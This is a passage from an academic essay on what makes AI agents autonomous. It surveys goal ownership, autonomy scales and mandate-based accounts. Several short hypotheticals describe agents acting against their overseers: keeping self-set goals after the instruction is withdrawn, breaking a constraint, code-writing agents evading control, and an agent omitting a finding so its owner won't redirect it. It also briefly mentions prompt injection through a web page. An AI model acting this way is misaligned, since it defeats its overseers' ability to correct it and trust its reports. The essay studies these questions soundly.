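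Sifakis can answer the reply by saying that a system's functions determine whether it is autonomous, while symbolic components make it easier to check whether people should trust it. This fits his account, which allows machine learning to predict failures and produce the options for dealing with them. His requirement that an agent represent norms is harder to reconcile with this answer. If the agent must store norms in a form that people can read, a fully learned system fails the requirement because of how its developers built it, which contradicts the 2018 principle. A learned system could qualify if the norms only have to influence its choices in the right way, but observing that it stops at red lights would not be enough to show that they do.

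## Goals of its own

Sifakis can count a robot taxi as autonomous even though someone else gave it the goal of carrying passengers. On a stricter view, a system is autonomous only if its goals are in some sense its own.

### The argument from self-government

The case for the stricter view has three premises:

1. To be autonomous is to govern oneself.
2. A system that governs itself sets its own ends.
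3. Designers or users set the ends of artefacts.

It follows that no artefact is autonomous. In *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe derive the second premise from the first through the Greek roots of the word, which mean "self law or self government". They think self-government presupposes an ability to generate one's own goals. In *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) come close to stating the third premise when they say that if somebody else designs a system and it can't form itself, its goals are its designer's and "extrinsic to it". Neither group accepts the conclusion, because both think engineers could build an artefact to which the third premise doesn't apply.

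Kant did much to link autonomy with self-government. According to *Between heteronomy and autonomy. The presage of intention*, he located human autonomy in the will's "being law to itself". The opposite is heteronomy, where the law comes from outside the will, and Kant counted a person's own appetites as outside it. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only to avoid losing customers is following a desire, while one who does it because honesty should bind everyone is obeying a self-given law. The argument about artefacts needs only the idea that the law comes from the agent, not Kant's further demand that it be a law for all rational beings, which would rule out autonomy for cats as well as robots.

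### Objections to the premises

Engineers can reply to the first premise that they use the word differently. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, conclude that "autonomy" is descriptive when applied to machines and normative when applied to humans. Calling a drone autonomous describes how it flies, whereas calling a patient autonomous usually means that doctors should respect the patient's decisions. This is a good answer to the charge that engineers misuse the word, but it doesn't address whether a machine has what people value in one another.

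The second premise doesn't account for the possibility that something can govern itself in some matters and not others. A self-governing region can run its own schools and fisheries under a constitution it didn't write. Similarly, a surgeon operates on whichever patients the hospital assigns but decides how to operate. A defender of the premise might say that the surgeon chose medicine and could resign. That is true, but this defense makes the surgeon's autonomy depend on a decision made twenty years ago.

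The third premise seems to set a standard that people can't meet either, because their goals also have outside causes. Nobody chose to feel hunger, and parents and teachers shape many other goals. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) say that every autonomous system starts with goals from a designer, "whether this is a programmer or, metaphorically, mother nature". A designer has plans for the system and evolution has none for anybody, but parents have plans too. If a couple raise their daughter to take over the family farm and she comes to love farming, few people would say that the goal still belongs to her parents. What she can do with the goal now, such as question it or give it up, seems to matter more than where it came from.

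Di Paolo and Iizuka object to the third premise for another reason. They deny that artificial autonomy is "futile by definition", because a designer could set up the conditions for a system to form itself instead of specifying the finished system. If they are right, the premise describes only how engineers have built machines so far, and an artefact could still be autonomous.

### Four strengths of the requirement

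"Sets its own ends" can mean at least four things, which the table lists roughly in order of how hard they are for an artefact to meet.

| Strength | What the system must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among given goals | Select which of the goals that people supplied to pursue now | The standing agent picks a bug from the backlog |
| Deriving subgoals | Work out goals that nobody listed, as means to a given goal | The task agent decides to write a test that reproduces the double charge |
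| Adopting new goals | Take on a goal that can go on guiding it after it stops serving a given one | A monkey that learned to crack things open for food tries to crack open whatever it finds |
| Having goals grounded in its own needs | Pursue goals whose success or failure affects whether it continues to exist | A bacterium swims towards food |

Sifakis calls choosing among given goals "goal management". One can tell a new goal from a subgoal by asking whether the system would still pursue it if the original goal disappeared. The task agent has no more use for its test if someone withdraws the bug report. However, the monkey in van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's example may go on cracking things open after it has eaten enough. They also mention octopuses that catch more prey by hunting alongside fish and might therefore start looking for fish. That sounds more like a subgoal, since an octopus would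 presumably stop looking if the fish no longer helped.

A system can meet a later requirement in the table without meeting the earlier ones. For example, a bacterium has needs but probably derives no subgoals. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil point out that single-celled organisms seem to react according to their kind rather than what each has learned.

The argument works only if "setting ends" has the same meaning in the second and third premises. If it means choosing among goals or deriving subgoals, the third premise is false, because coding agents already do both. If it means having goals grounded in needs, the third premise is true of almost every machine today, but the second becomes doubtful. A hunger striker pursues a political goal at the expense of her bodily needs, yet she still seems to govern herself. Kant would have been more inclined to deny autonomy to someone who acted only from hunger.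 The argument is most plausible if setting ends means adopting new goals, but then we have to study artefacts to find out whether they do so.

### Castelfranchi on adopting other people's goals

Castelfranchi's *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995) distinguishes executive from motivational autonomy. Roughly, an agent with executive autonomy decides how to carry out a goal, and one with motivational autonomy has goals of its own. In later lecture slides, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011), he calls the second kind "goal-Autonomy" and describes it as the complete form of autonomy. He also treats autonomy as relational, so an agent can be autonomous from one party but not from another. For example, a software agent might be free to refuse its user's requests but not its developer's.

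An agent with its own goals can still work for others. In Castelfranchi's account, agent x adopts agent y's goal p if x comes to have that goal because x believes that y has it. He writes this as

(Goal-adopt x y p) = (R-Goal x p (Bel x (Goal y p))),

where "R-Goal" marks a goal that x holds only as long as the belief lasts. Suppose that a café's ordering agent asks a bakery's agent for 40 rolls by seven o'clock. The bakery's agent adopts the goal because selling rolls serves its own goal of making a profit, and drops it if the café cancels. Agents can also adopt goals to cooperate on a common aim or, more rarely, out of altruism, so having goals of one's own doesn't mean being selfish.

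To protect this independence, Castelfranchi proposes a "double filter" against influence, which gives an agent control over its beliefs and its goals. Others can influence its goals only indirectly, and they can't change its beliefs with promises or threats. A higher price might persuade the bakery's agent to supply more rolls, but it wouldn't convince the agent that a broken oven works. An LLM-driven tool that obeys an instruction hidden in a web page lacks such a filter, because a stranger's text becomes its goal directly. The filter doesn't guarantee that every adopted goal is good for the agent. *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a blog post about a book by Conte and Castelfranchi, explains that one agent can lead another to adopt a goal that doesn't serve the other's interests.

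This account focuses more on how an agent handles requests than on where its first goals come from. Castelfranchi's slides list both evolved and designed goals as "inborn/given". The bakery's agent could therefore have got its profit goal from a programmer and still decide for itself which orders to accept.

### Luck and d'Inverno on motivations

*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) defines autonomous agents as those that generate their own goals. It uses "agent" broadly, for any object that serves a goal. A coffee cup is an agent while it holds somebody's coffee, because it serves the goal of the person who filled it, and is only an object when it stands unused. If every agent got its goals from another agent, the goals would have no origin, so some agents must generate their own.

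Luck and d'Inverno say that autonomous agents generate their own goals from motivations, which are desires or preferences that can lead to goals. Greed, for example, is a motivation that might produce the goal of robbing a bank. They imagine a factory robot motivated by achievement (fitting tyres to cars), hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). It normally fits tyres, but when its power runs low it switches to recharging, and when it is about to overheat it pauses. They call the robot autonomous because it generates these goals in response to its environment.

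Luck and colleagues represent a motivation as a triple ⟨m, v, b⟩, where m is the kind of motivation, v is its strength, and b is True if the strength is fixed. Suppose the robot starts the day with ⟨achievement, 0.6, True⟩ and ⟨hunger, 0.2, False⟩. If the strongest motivation determines what the robot does, it fits tyres. By mid-afternoon hunger has risen to 0.7, so the robot goes to recharge, and hunger falls again.

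But somebody gave the robot its three motivations, so the same problem arises for them. Luck and d'Inverno end the chain by defining motivations as "non-derivative", which means that they don't come from any further goal, but they can still come from a designer. Generating a goal may also just mean retrieving one from a repository of known goals, which Luck and colleagues allow. If the designer filled the repository, the robot is choosing among given goals, with a preference that changes during the day.

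Luck and colleagues' account explains why depending on others needn't reduce autonomy. They say that an autonomous agent can decide to follow an expert's judgment when this serves its interests. They contrast this voluntary service with a case in which Steve knocks Mark unconscious and uses him as a hat stand. Mark then serves the goal of holding hats without having adopted it.

### Goals grounded in needs

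A third group of researchers holds that a goal belongs to a system if the system's continuation depends on it. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions for agency. The system must distinguish itself from its surroundings (individuality), be the active source of what it does (interactional asymmetry), and regulate its activity by norms that come from itself (normativity). The table gives four of the paper's cases.

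| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| A person's tremor in Parkinson's disease | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bacterium has norms because it must take in food to keep rebuilding itself, including its membrane. If it fails, it falls apart, whether or not anyone is watching. Barandiaran and colleagues think that a robot typically counts as a single thing with a purpose only because an observer or designer treats it as one. They argue that not every agent can depend on an observer in this way, because the observer is also an agent and would need another observer, and so on. Luck and d'Inverno used a similar regress to argue for motivations, but Barandiaran and colleagues end theirs with systems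 that produce and maintain themselves.

Self-maintenance in Sifakis's sense is less demanding than a bacterium's. A robot with a flat battery can sit unused for a year and work again once someone charges it, but a bacterium that goes without energy for long enough loses the structure that made it a bacterium. Di Paolo and Iizuka call the bacterium's situation "precarious" because its component processes would run down without the organisation they jointly sustain.

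Pim Haselager's criterion is easier for a robot to meet. In *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy* (2005), he contrasts roboticists' interest in robots doing tasks independently with philosophers' interest in choosing one's own goals. He suggests a third question, what makes a goal one's own, and answers that it is the body and the continuing attempt to keep it stable. A blog post about the paper, *Autonomy* (2007), gives the example of a robot that regulates its energy level. The robot is in some way pursuing a goal of its own, because the goal matters to its success or failure, although it isn't free to ignore that goal.

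This separates owning a goal from choosing it. People don't choose to need water, but their thirst is still theirs. It also means that a single machine can have some goals of its own and others that belong to someone else. A robot vacuum that returns to its charger might have recharging as its own goal, while cleaning the carpet remains its owner's goal. Even recharging may not be the vacuum's own goal, since the manufacturer presumably made it recharge so that it could go on cleaning.

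Di Paolo and Iizuka tested the idea that a module for setting goals is enough to make a system autonomous. They simulated an agent that moves left and right beneath falling circles and diamonds. An outside signal indicated which shape to catch, and the best versions succeeded more than 85% of the time over a fairly wide range of sizes. They then replaced the signal with a small circuit inside the agent, whose output depended on its own rhythm and on sensor input. With this circuit, the agent caught circles on some occasions and avoided them on others.

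They built this agent to show how not to model autonomy. They point out that the circuit could just as well have steered the agent by remote control from another room. They conclude that "autonomy is not a function" but a property of how a system is organised, a view that conflicts directly with Sifakis's. But their argument may rule out too much. If the part of a person's brain that controls hunger sat in another room and communicated by radio, the hunger would still seem to be the person's own. They could answer that this part of the brain needs the body to eat to survive, while the circuit doesn't depend on what the agent catches. That answer would rest the argument on survival and make the circuit's location irrelevant.

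The requirement that goals be grounded in needs does not restrict them to living things. Barandiaran and colleagues say explicitly that their definition covers more than organisms, and they allow psychological or cultural norms if an individual internalises them. That would help account for the hunger striker, whose cause may be part of an identity that she works to sustain. It also makes the requirement harder to apply, because it is less obvious what counts as failure for an identity than for a cell, which visibly falls apart when it fails to maintain itself.

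### How researchers apply the requirement to language models

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil wanted a test for agency that didn't require life or consciousness. They distinguish self-driven systems from authentic ones. A self-driving laboratory forms hypotheses, runs experiments and uses the results to form new hypotheses, so it can work for a long time without human feedback, but people still determine what it does and how. What an authentic system does, and how, depends on what that particular system has experienced and learned. Such a system is "purposive" as well as goal-directed, because it develops new goals while pursuing the ones it started with.

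They applied this to two systems from 2023. Coscientist, which Boiko and colleagues built around GPT-4, carries out chemistry experiments. When asked to perform a reaction, it can search the web for suitable conditions, calculate quantities and operate laboratory equipment. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged it more like a tool than an agent. It had a fixed set of four modules, and its memory reset after each experiment, so it had no history from which new goals could develop.

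The second system was a simulated town by Park and colleagues, in which an LLM controls each character. Every character starts with a paragraph about its personality, job and relationships, then stores its experiences and uses them to plan its days. The researchers prompted one character, Isabella, to organise a Valentine's party. Isabella invited nine others, three of whom invited more. Some guests changed their plans, while others declined. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think there is a case for calling these characters genuine agents within the simulation, though Park and colleagues compared them to animated Disney characters. The party was a new goal for the guests, but it came from Isabella, whose goal came from the researchers.

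Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that LLM-driven systems were not yet agents, but that a system could become one if it combined Coscientist's tools with the characters' memory and an ability to learn or write new tools. Current systems have much of this. The standing agent keeps notes from earlier jobs, and a coding agent can write a script and reuse it. It is still unclear whether these systems develop new purposes or only better ways of serving the ones they were given.

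In *From Text to Life*, Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues (2024) survey artificial life, the study of lifelike systems in software and hardware. They call systems "autotelic" if they can learn to represent, generate, select and pursue their own goals. They mention research on agents that set their own goals out of curiosity or surprise, and some LLM-driven agents that propose goals using what the model learned in training. They say most LLM-driven agents are already autonomous in a permissive sense, because they have some control over how to act.

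They also describe two limits. A language model is dormant between calls, and many researchers consider it out of reach for a digital agent to sustain itself by managing its own matter and energy. At the time, the agents' abilities also came mostly from top-down design, not from intrinsic motivation. Unlike Barandiaran and colleagues, Nisioti and colleagues assume that autonomy exists only as an observer's judgment. On that assumption, there may be no fact beyond that judgment about whether a goal belongs to the system.

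### An agent told to "do something useful"

Suppose a museum manager gives an LLM-driven agent access to the museum's files and email and tells it only to "do something useful". The agent considers labelling old photographs, repairing links on the website and correcting the volunteer rota, which has two people on the desk on Saturday and nobody on Sunday. It decides to correct the rota.

The agent made a choice, but not strictly among given goals, because the manager supplied no list and the agent had to come up with the options itself. It also derives subgoals, such as finding out who is free on Sunday and writing to them. The whole rota project could be a subgoal too, since the agent took it on as a way of being useful. A vague instruction leaves the agent much more to decide than a precise one, but the manager still set the overall goal.

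The manager could test whether the agent has adopted a new goal by withdrawing the instruction. If the agent then stops correcting the rota, it was doing so only as a means of being useful. But if the agent has written "check the rota every Monday" in its notes and still does so months later, when its only instruction is to translate letters, it has a goal that no longer serves anything the manager asked for. The manager might well regard this as a fault and delete the note. On some accounts, this power to overrule the agent matters to its autonomy, but the origin of its goals does not. Luck and colleagues warn that autonomy in their strong sense can be undesirable, and very dangerous in a system that controls weapons.

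The agent may also stop as soon as the rota is finished. Di Paolo and Iizuka observe that people who complete a task can ask themselves, "And now what?", and so form a new goal. A harness can produce something similar by sending the model the same question after every job, but then the question comes from the harness's programmer. An agent that scheduled its own next session without being told to would come closer to what people do.

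The goal in the example is not grounded in the agent's needs. If nobody turns up on Sunday, the museum has a problem, but the agent runs as before. The case would be less clear if the agent had to earn the money for its own computing time and the museum paid it only for useful work. Haselager might then have some reason to call earning money the agent's own goal, though the agent has no body to keep stable. Barandiaran and colleagues would probably still disagree, because the model's files would remain intact on a disk after the money ran out, and someone could start the model again.

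## Independence from people: levels, permission and authority

Many researchers define autonomy by how people and machines divide powers, regardless of where the machine's goals came from. For example, a museum manager may give an agent access to the files and email but can still delete its notes, rewrite its instructions or switch it off. On this view, autonomy is a relation between a system and the people around it, so the same software can be more autonomous in one museum than in another if only the second museum's manager insists on approving its emails.

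### Scales for seabed robots and cars

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, trace today's autonomy levels back to Sheridan and Verplank, who studied in 1978 how people on the surface could share control of undersea robots with a computer. Later researchers usually give their ten levels in roughly this form:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and does everything.
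2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to object, then acts.
7. It acts and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

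The scale measures how much of a decision people keep and, from level 7 upwards, how much they learn about it. If a robot finds a leaking valve while its operator is away, the valve stays open at level 5 until the operator returns, but at level 6 the robot closes it once the time to object runs out.

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scale by rating four stages of a task separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The seabed robot might collect sonar readings, identify the leak and turn the valve by itself, but leave the choice of valve to the operator. It would rate high on three stages and low on one, which a single number can't express. *Balancing Autonomy and Alignment* (Händler, 2023) takes a similar approach to teams of LLM-driven agents, rating 12 aspects of a system's design separately, each as static, adaptive or self-organising.

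The best-known scale of autonomy is the Society of Automotive Engineers' (SAE) six levels for cars, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) summarise in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. At level 0 the driver does everything. A level 1 car has one system that assists the driver, and a level 2 car combines several, but the driver has to stay engaged. At level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, with a driver ready to take over. A level 4 car needs no driver under specific conditions, and a level 5 car needs none anywhere.

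The SAE scale measures how a car and its driver divide the work of driving, and under what conditions. It doesn't measure how well or how widely the car can drive. A shuttle that needs no driver on one campus road is level 4, while a car that steers and brakes on every motorway in the country is level 2 if its driver has to keep watching.

### Five scales for AI agents

Several autonomy scales for AI agents appeared in 2025, and they don't all measure the same thing. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* rates the role an agent leaves to its user. Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* rates how far an agent makes decisions independently of a human teammate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the SAE levels to measure an agent's independence from its principal, the person or people who direct it.

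Two other scales depend more on the system itself. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the German think tank Interface, combines the range of an agent's tasks, who controls when and how it acts, and which tools and environments it can reach. It is meant to help courts decide who is liable for harm. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, rates how much of a program's operation the model controls.

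| Scale | What it rates | Levels, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | 1: operator, who plans and directs the work. 2: collaborator, who shares it. 3: consultant, who gives advice and preferences. 4: approver, who deals with obstacles and consequential actions. 5: observer, who can only watch or use an emergency off-switch |
| Mirsky | Decisions made without a human teammate | 0: none. 1: supports what a person does. 2: handles well-defined subtasks. 3: works alone in some conditions and decides when to hand over. 4: works alone within constraints, but people can override it. 5: works alone in all conditions |
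| Interface | Range of tasks, control and access | 1–2: narrow tasks with substantial oversight. 3–4: more advanced decisions, with responsibility starting to move to developers. 5: independent decisions with minimal intervention |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Independence from the principal | 0: acts only as the principal dictates. 1: one automated task. 2: several, with the principal ready to take control. 3: most tasks, with input on critical decisions. 4: all tasks in certain circumstances. 5: all tasks, without oversight or control |
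| Mitchell and colleagues | The model's control over the program | Simple processor: none. Router: chooses between branches. Tool call: chooses a function and its inputs. Multi-step agent: decides what to do next and whether to continue. Fully autonomous agent: writes and runs new code |

An agent can be at the top of one scale and well below the top of another. Suppose an agent spends months monitoring a reservoir and issuing warnings with a fixed set of tools, and its user can only switch it off. Feng and colleagues would put it at level 5, the top of their scale, but Mitchell and colleagues would class it as only a multi-step agent because it writes no code. An agent that writes a short program to tidy a spreadsheet but needs its user's approval for every step would be at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale and near the bottom of Feng and colleagues'.

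Some of the levels are also ambiguous. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe full autonomy as being "able to" perform all tasks without oversight or control. This could mean that the system would perform them successfully if people left it alone, or that people actually do leave it alone. Interface puts level 3 among the levels where responsibility starts to shift to developers, but later groups it with levels 1 and 2, where the user is more clearly in charge.

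### Handing over and refusing

Mirsky's level 3 requires an agent to recognise its limits. The example is a surgical robot that stitches a wound by itself but calls the surgeon if the wound bleeds unexpectedly. A level 2 robot vacuum also sometimes needs help, for instance with a new obstacle. The surgical robot ranks higher because it decides when to transfer control.

This doesn't fit easily with a scale that measures how little an agent involves its user. A robot that kept stitching through the bleeding would involve the surgeon less, but it would fail Mirsky's condition for level 3. Asking for help can therefore show either that an agent depends on people or that it can judge for itself when it needs them.

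Mirsky also considers when an agent should refuse an instruction. A guide dog learns to disobey a command to cross the road if a car is coming. Mirsky describes five steps, from earlier work with Peter Stone, that could let a robot do something similar. The robot needs a standing objective, such as keeping its handler safe, and has to understand what the handler wants now. It then infers how the handler plans to get there, checks that plan against both objectives and, if there is a conflict, looks for a way to resolve it. For example, the next turn might be safe but lead to a dangerous crossing ten minutes later, so the robot proposes another route before they set off.

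Disobedience means something different at higher levels. A warehouse robot at level 4 already works alone inside a fence, so it could disobey only by breaking a constraint, perhaps by driving through the fence to get explosives away from a fire. At level 5 the agent has no instructions or constraints to override, so it could disobey only by rejecting its whole mission. The warehouse example also shows that an agent may be able to do something nobody has permitted.

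### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They argue that developers can deliberately choose this level, whatever the agent's capabilities. They illustrate this with a research agent that always has the same model, tools and environment and receives the same request for a report on generative AI.

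At level 1 the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises articles. At level 2 the agent drafts a plan that the user can edit directly, and the two divide the work. At level 3 the user can only comment on the plan, and the agent rewrites it. At level 4 the agent shows its plan without asking for feedback and contacts the user only for things like a login page or final confirmation of the report's format. At level 5 the agent revises its own plan as it goes, and the user can only read the activity log or shut everything down.

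This is a thought experiment, but it is a convincing argument that capability doesn't determine autonomy. Feng and colleagues also give the opposite example, a highly autonomous agent with very limited powers. It can use only a calculator but runs continuously in the background without supervision.

Under their definition of autonomy, the "user" can be another AI agent. An agent that refers every decision to a supervising agent therefore has low autonomy, even if no person has checked either agent for a week. Someone concerned about human control would also want a rating for the two agents as a combined system.

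Developers can lower an agent's autonomy more freely than they can raise it. They can make almost any agent ask for approval, but an agent that works alone has to cope with whatever goes wrong. Even a level 4 agent must be able to tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval, and Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem. Similarly, developers can't bring an agent to Mirsky's third level simply by deciding that it will recognise its own limits.

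Feng and colleagues' test also makes the separation between autonomy and capability less clear. An evaluator first gives the agent a set of tasks without any help and rates it at level 5 if it does well enough. Otherwise the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent passes. The test therefore measures the least help the agent needs, which depends largely on its capability. Their definition of autonomy instead concerns how much involvement the developers designed in.

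### Capability and permission

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, use two scales to decide how much freedom to give AI agents at ExxonMobil. One rates what a system can do, and the other rates what the company allows it to do.

| Level | Capability | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns and returns results when called | "Hands on": people do the work and call the agent for single tasks |
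| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | "Instructions on": the agent advises and people act |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to complete a task that people define | "Eyes on": the agent acts under supervision, with approval, reversal or other safeguards |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | "Mind on": people set goals and limits but don't approve each step |
| 5 | Runs a whole operation, monitoring it and adapting | "Mind off": people set policies, and the agent decides within them |

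Reviewers first assess a system's capability, which sets the highest permission level it can receive. They then assess the risk at that level and, if it is unacceptable, consider lower ones. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, the company shouldn't deploy the system without redesigning it.

Zheng and colleagues describe two systems in use. The first finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. They rate its capability at 4 but its permission at 3, because a badly managed repair job could corrupt other systems that rely on the data. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It has a capability of 3 and a permission of 2, so it only advises. Its permission is lower because a wrong choice of equipment is hard to reverse once it is down a well, and because the system's conclusions are harder to check than the first system's.

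Both systems have less permission than their capability would allow. Zheng and colleagues say a less capable system could also get more freedom within a narrow scope. But permission can't exceed capability on their scale, so the scale can't classify Feng and colleagues' unsupervised calculator agent.

All four combinations of high and low capability and permission are possible. Suppose, for example, that a theatre uses software to handle ticket refunds.

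| | Low permission | High permission |
|---|---|---|
| Low capability | A program fills in the ticket price on a refund form, and a clerk checks and sends it | A program refunds the full price of every ticket for a cancelled show without asking anyone |
| High capability | An agent works out fair refunds for complicated cases, such as a group booking partly paid for with vouchers, but a manager approves each payment | The same agent pays the refunds without asking |

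The agent that pays refunds by itself is the most autonomous of the four by almost any definition, and the program that fills in forms is the least. The other two, the simple program that pays automatically and the sophisticated agent that waits for a manager, are harder to rank. For Feng and colleagues, the program is more autonomous because it involves no people. Sifakis would call the program automated because it follows one fixed rule, while the agent may perform several of his five functions.

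The danger of high permission depends on the task. The simple program is fairly safe while it handles only cancelled shows, but it would waste a lot of money if the theatre let it answer every refund request. Liu and colleagues therefore combine Feng and colleagues' levels with 12 other ratings, such as whether people can reverse the agent's actions and how sensitive its data is. A high-risk score on any of the 12 puts an agent in the top risk tier, even if its user directs everything it does.

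Permission also differs from what an agent is able to do. If the theatre's agent has the password to the payment system, it could ignore the rule about approval and pay a refund without asking, but if only the manager has the password, it can't. The agent has the same permission in both cases, but the first arrangement relies on the agent following the rule.

Approval can also become a formality. Feng and colleagues warn that users may lose interest and approve requests without reading them. They also consider the risks of a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself similar to those of a level 4 agent that needs one click from its user to do so.

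### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build agents at the top of their scale. They judged how giving an agent more control would affect 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They concluded that more control could make agents more helpful and efficient, but that for privacy, safety and security it mainly increases the risks.

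They think the last step on the scale matters most because it removes a safeguard. At the four lower levels, developers control which code an agent can run, so they can prevent it from communicating with outsiders, for example. An agent that writes and runs its own code might get around that restriction or even override human control. They see no clear benefit of full autonomy that would justify the danger and prefer semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control.

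They support this with a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the mistake. The incident is a good reason to keep a person between a warning and a missile launch. But those computers weren't writing their own code, so the example doesn't show that the line belongs at the last step of the scale.

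Mitchell and colleagues also discuss the opposing view. Some researchers think that building fully autonomous agents would help us understand human intelligence, or that such systems could make up for human error and irrationality. Others expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, to be fully autonomous, and hope it will help to end hunger or limit climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over AGI if anyone develops it. The main question is whether those benefits depend on full autonomy, and neither side has much evidence about that.

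Other researchers accept most of the argument but allow exceptions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, the system is robustly aligned with human aims, and its capabilities are significantly limited. Feng and colleagues say the risks of level 5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. But they think careful development might be justified inside a closed simulation, or where user intervention makes the results worse, for example because the information is too complex for people to follow.

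The argument also depends on what "fully autonomous" means. Mitchell and colleagues' scale applies the term to any agent whose model creates and runs new code. This includes a coding agent that writes a ten-line script and runs it on an isolated computer with no internet connection, where it would have little chance of overriding anyone. But Mitchell and colleagues also define fully autonomous agents as able to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". Such agents are easier to accept as dangerous, because they can exceed their limits by definition, but far fewer systems fit this description. The argument is therefore most convincing against agents that people can't reliably constrain, whether or not those agents write code.

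### When nobody retains authority

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, published in September, replaces levels with a single question: does anyone hold a mandate over the agent? A mandate is a record of what the agent may do on someone's behalf. That person or organisation, the principal, creates the mandate by authorising the agent and can revoke it. If Jₜ is the mandate in force at time t, then an agent is

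autonomous if Jₜ = ∅, and delegated if Jₜ ≠ ∅.

The symbol ∅ means no mandate. The classification applies only to agents. For Ferreira, an agent must have standing commitments, perception, a judgment of what matters in the situation, a choice among permitted actions, and feedback. A thermostat does not meet these requirements, but its temperature setting is a very simple mandate, so Ferreira calls the thermostat a delegated system rather than a delegated agent.

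Ferreira separates retained authority from two other relations that people often confuse with it. One is where the agent's goals come from. An agent can be autonomous even if somebody else gave it its goals, as long as nobody keeps authority over how it pursues them. The other is ownership, which includes the power to shut the agent down. Shutting an agent down stops it from running, whereas revoking its mandate ends its right to act for the principal. Different parties can hold these powers, as when a company runs an agent on its servers for a customer who decides what the agent should do.

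The results differ from ordinary usage. A self-driving car is delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, however well it drives. The colleague refused to call the overnight bug-fixing tool autonomous because people had chosen the bug and could switch the tool off. Ferreira would accept the first reason if those people could also withdraw or change the task, but would consider the off-switch irrelevant.

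A mandate can also pass from one agent to another. If Sarah allows a travel agent program to spend £500 and it uses a booking agent, it can authorise the booking agent to spend up to £500. The booking agent is delegated even though its instructions came from software. If several parties impose strict limits, the booking agent may do only what all of them allow.

This account is useful for deciding who should answer for an agent's behaviour. The principal is responsible while a mandate is in force, and otherwise the owner is. Ferreira therefore wants every agent, including an autonomous one, to have an identifiable owner who can shut it down.

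However, the account separates autonomy completely from ability. Better planning or learning could never make an agent autonomous, but its principal could do so in a minute by giving up the mandate. Revoking a mandate can have the same effect. Suppose Sarah withdraws the travel agent's authority but forgets to shut it down, and it keeps looking for flights. If nobody else holds a mandate over it, it has become autonomous. People would at least want a name for an agent that keeps working after its authority has ended, even if calling it autonomous may sound strange.

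### An agent that its owner never stops

Suppose a retired astronomer sets up an LLM-driven agent to catalogue variable stars (stars whose brightness changes). The agent chooses which stars to follow, downloads images from public archives and publishes a list every month. The astronomer never looks at the agent again, and the bank pays for the server automatically for six years.

If the astronomer gave up any say over the project at the start and can only switch off the server, the agent is autonomous by Ferreira's definition, because the power to shut it down isn't a mandate. If the astronomer kept the right to cancel the project or tell the agent to study comets instead, the agent is delegated, even though the astronomer never used this right, because the definition depends on who retains authority, not how often they use it.

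The agent might do the same things in both cases, so nobody could tell from six years of its logs which kind it was. Ferreira can accept this, because the two terms describe an authority relationship rather than a degree of agency. Feng and colleagues' scale would also separate the cases. An agent with only an off-switch is at level 5, but one whose user can send it new instructions is at a lower level, even if the user never sends any. Wooldridge and Jennings, by contrast, asked whether an agent operates without direct intervention and has some control over its actions, and this agent meets both criteria in either case.

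A power to interfere is worth counting even if nobody uses it. The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. The slave also has reason to keep the master happy. An agent could be in a similar position if it considered how the astronomer who owns it might react, for example by leaving out a doubtful discovery that might lead the astronomer to change its instructions. If the agent has no information about the astronomer and never considers this possibility, the unused power doesn't affect what it does, but the power still matters to anyone who wants to know whether a person could correct the agent.

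The case becomes harder if the astronomer loses the only password, and so still has the right to change the agent's goals but no way to do it. Ferreira describes a mandate by what the agent is entitled to do, which suggests that the agent is still delegated. But if the classification is meant to identify who can direct the agent and answer for it, a right that nobody can exercise isn't enough. It would be better to require both the right to redirect an agent and a working way to do it. By that standard, the agent becomes autonomous when the astronomer loses the password, even though nothing about the agent itself has changed.

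## Judging an LLM-driven tool by the criteria

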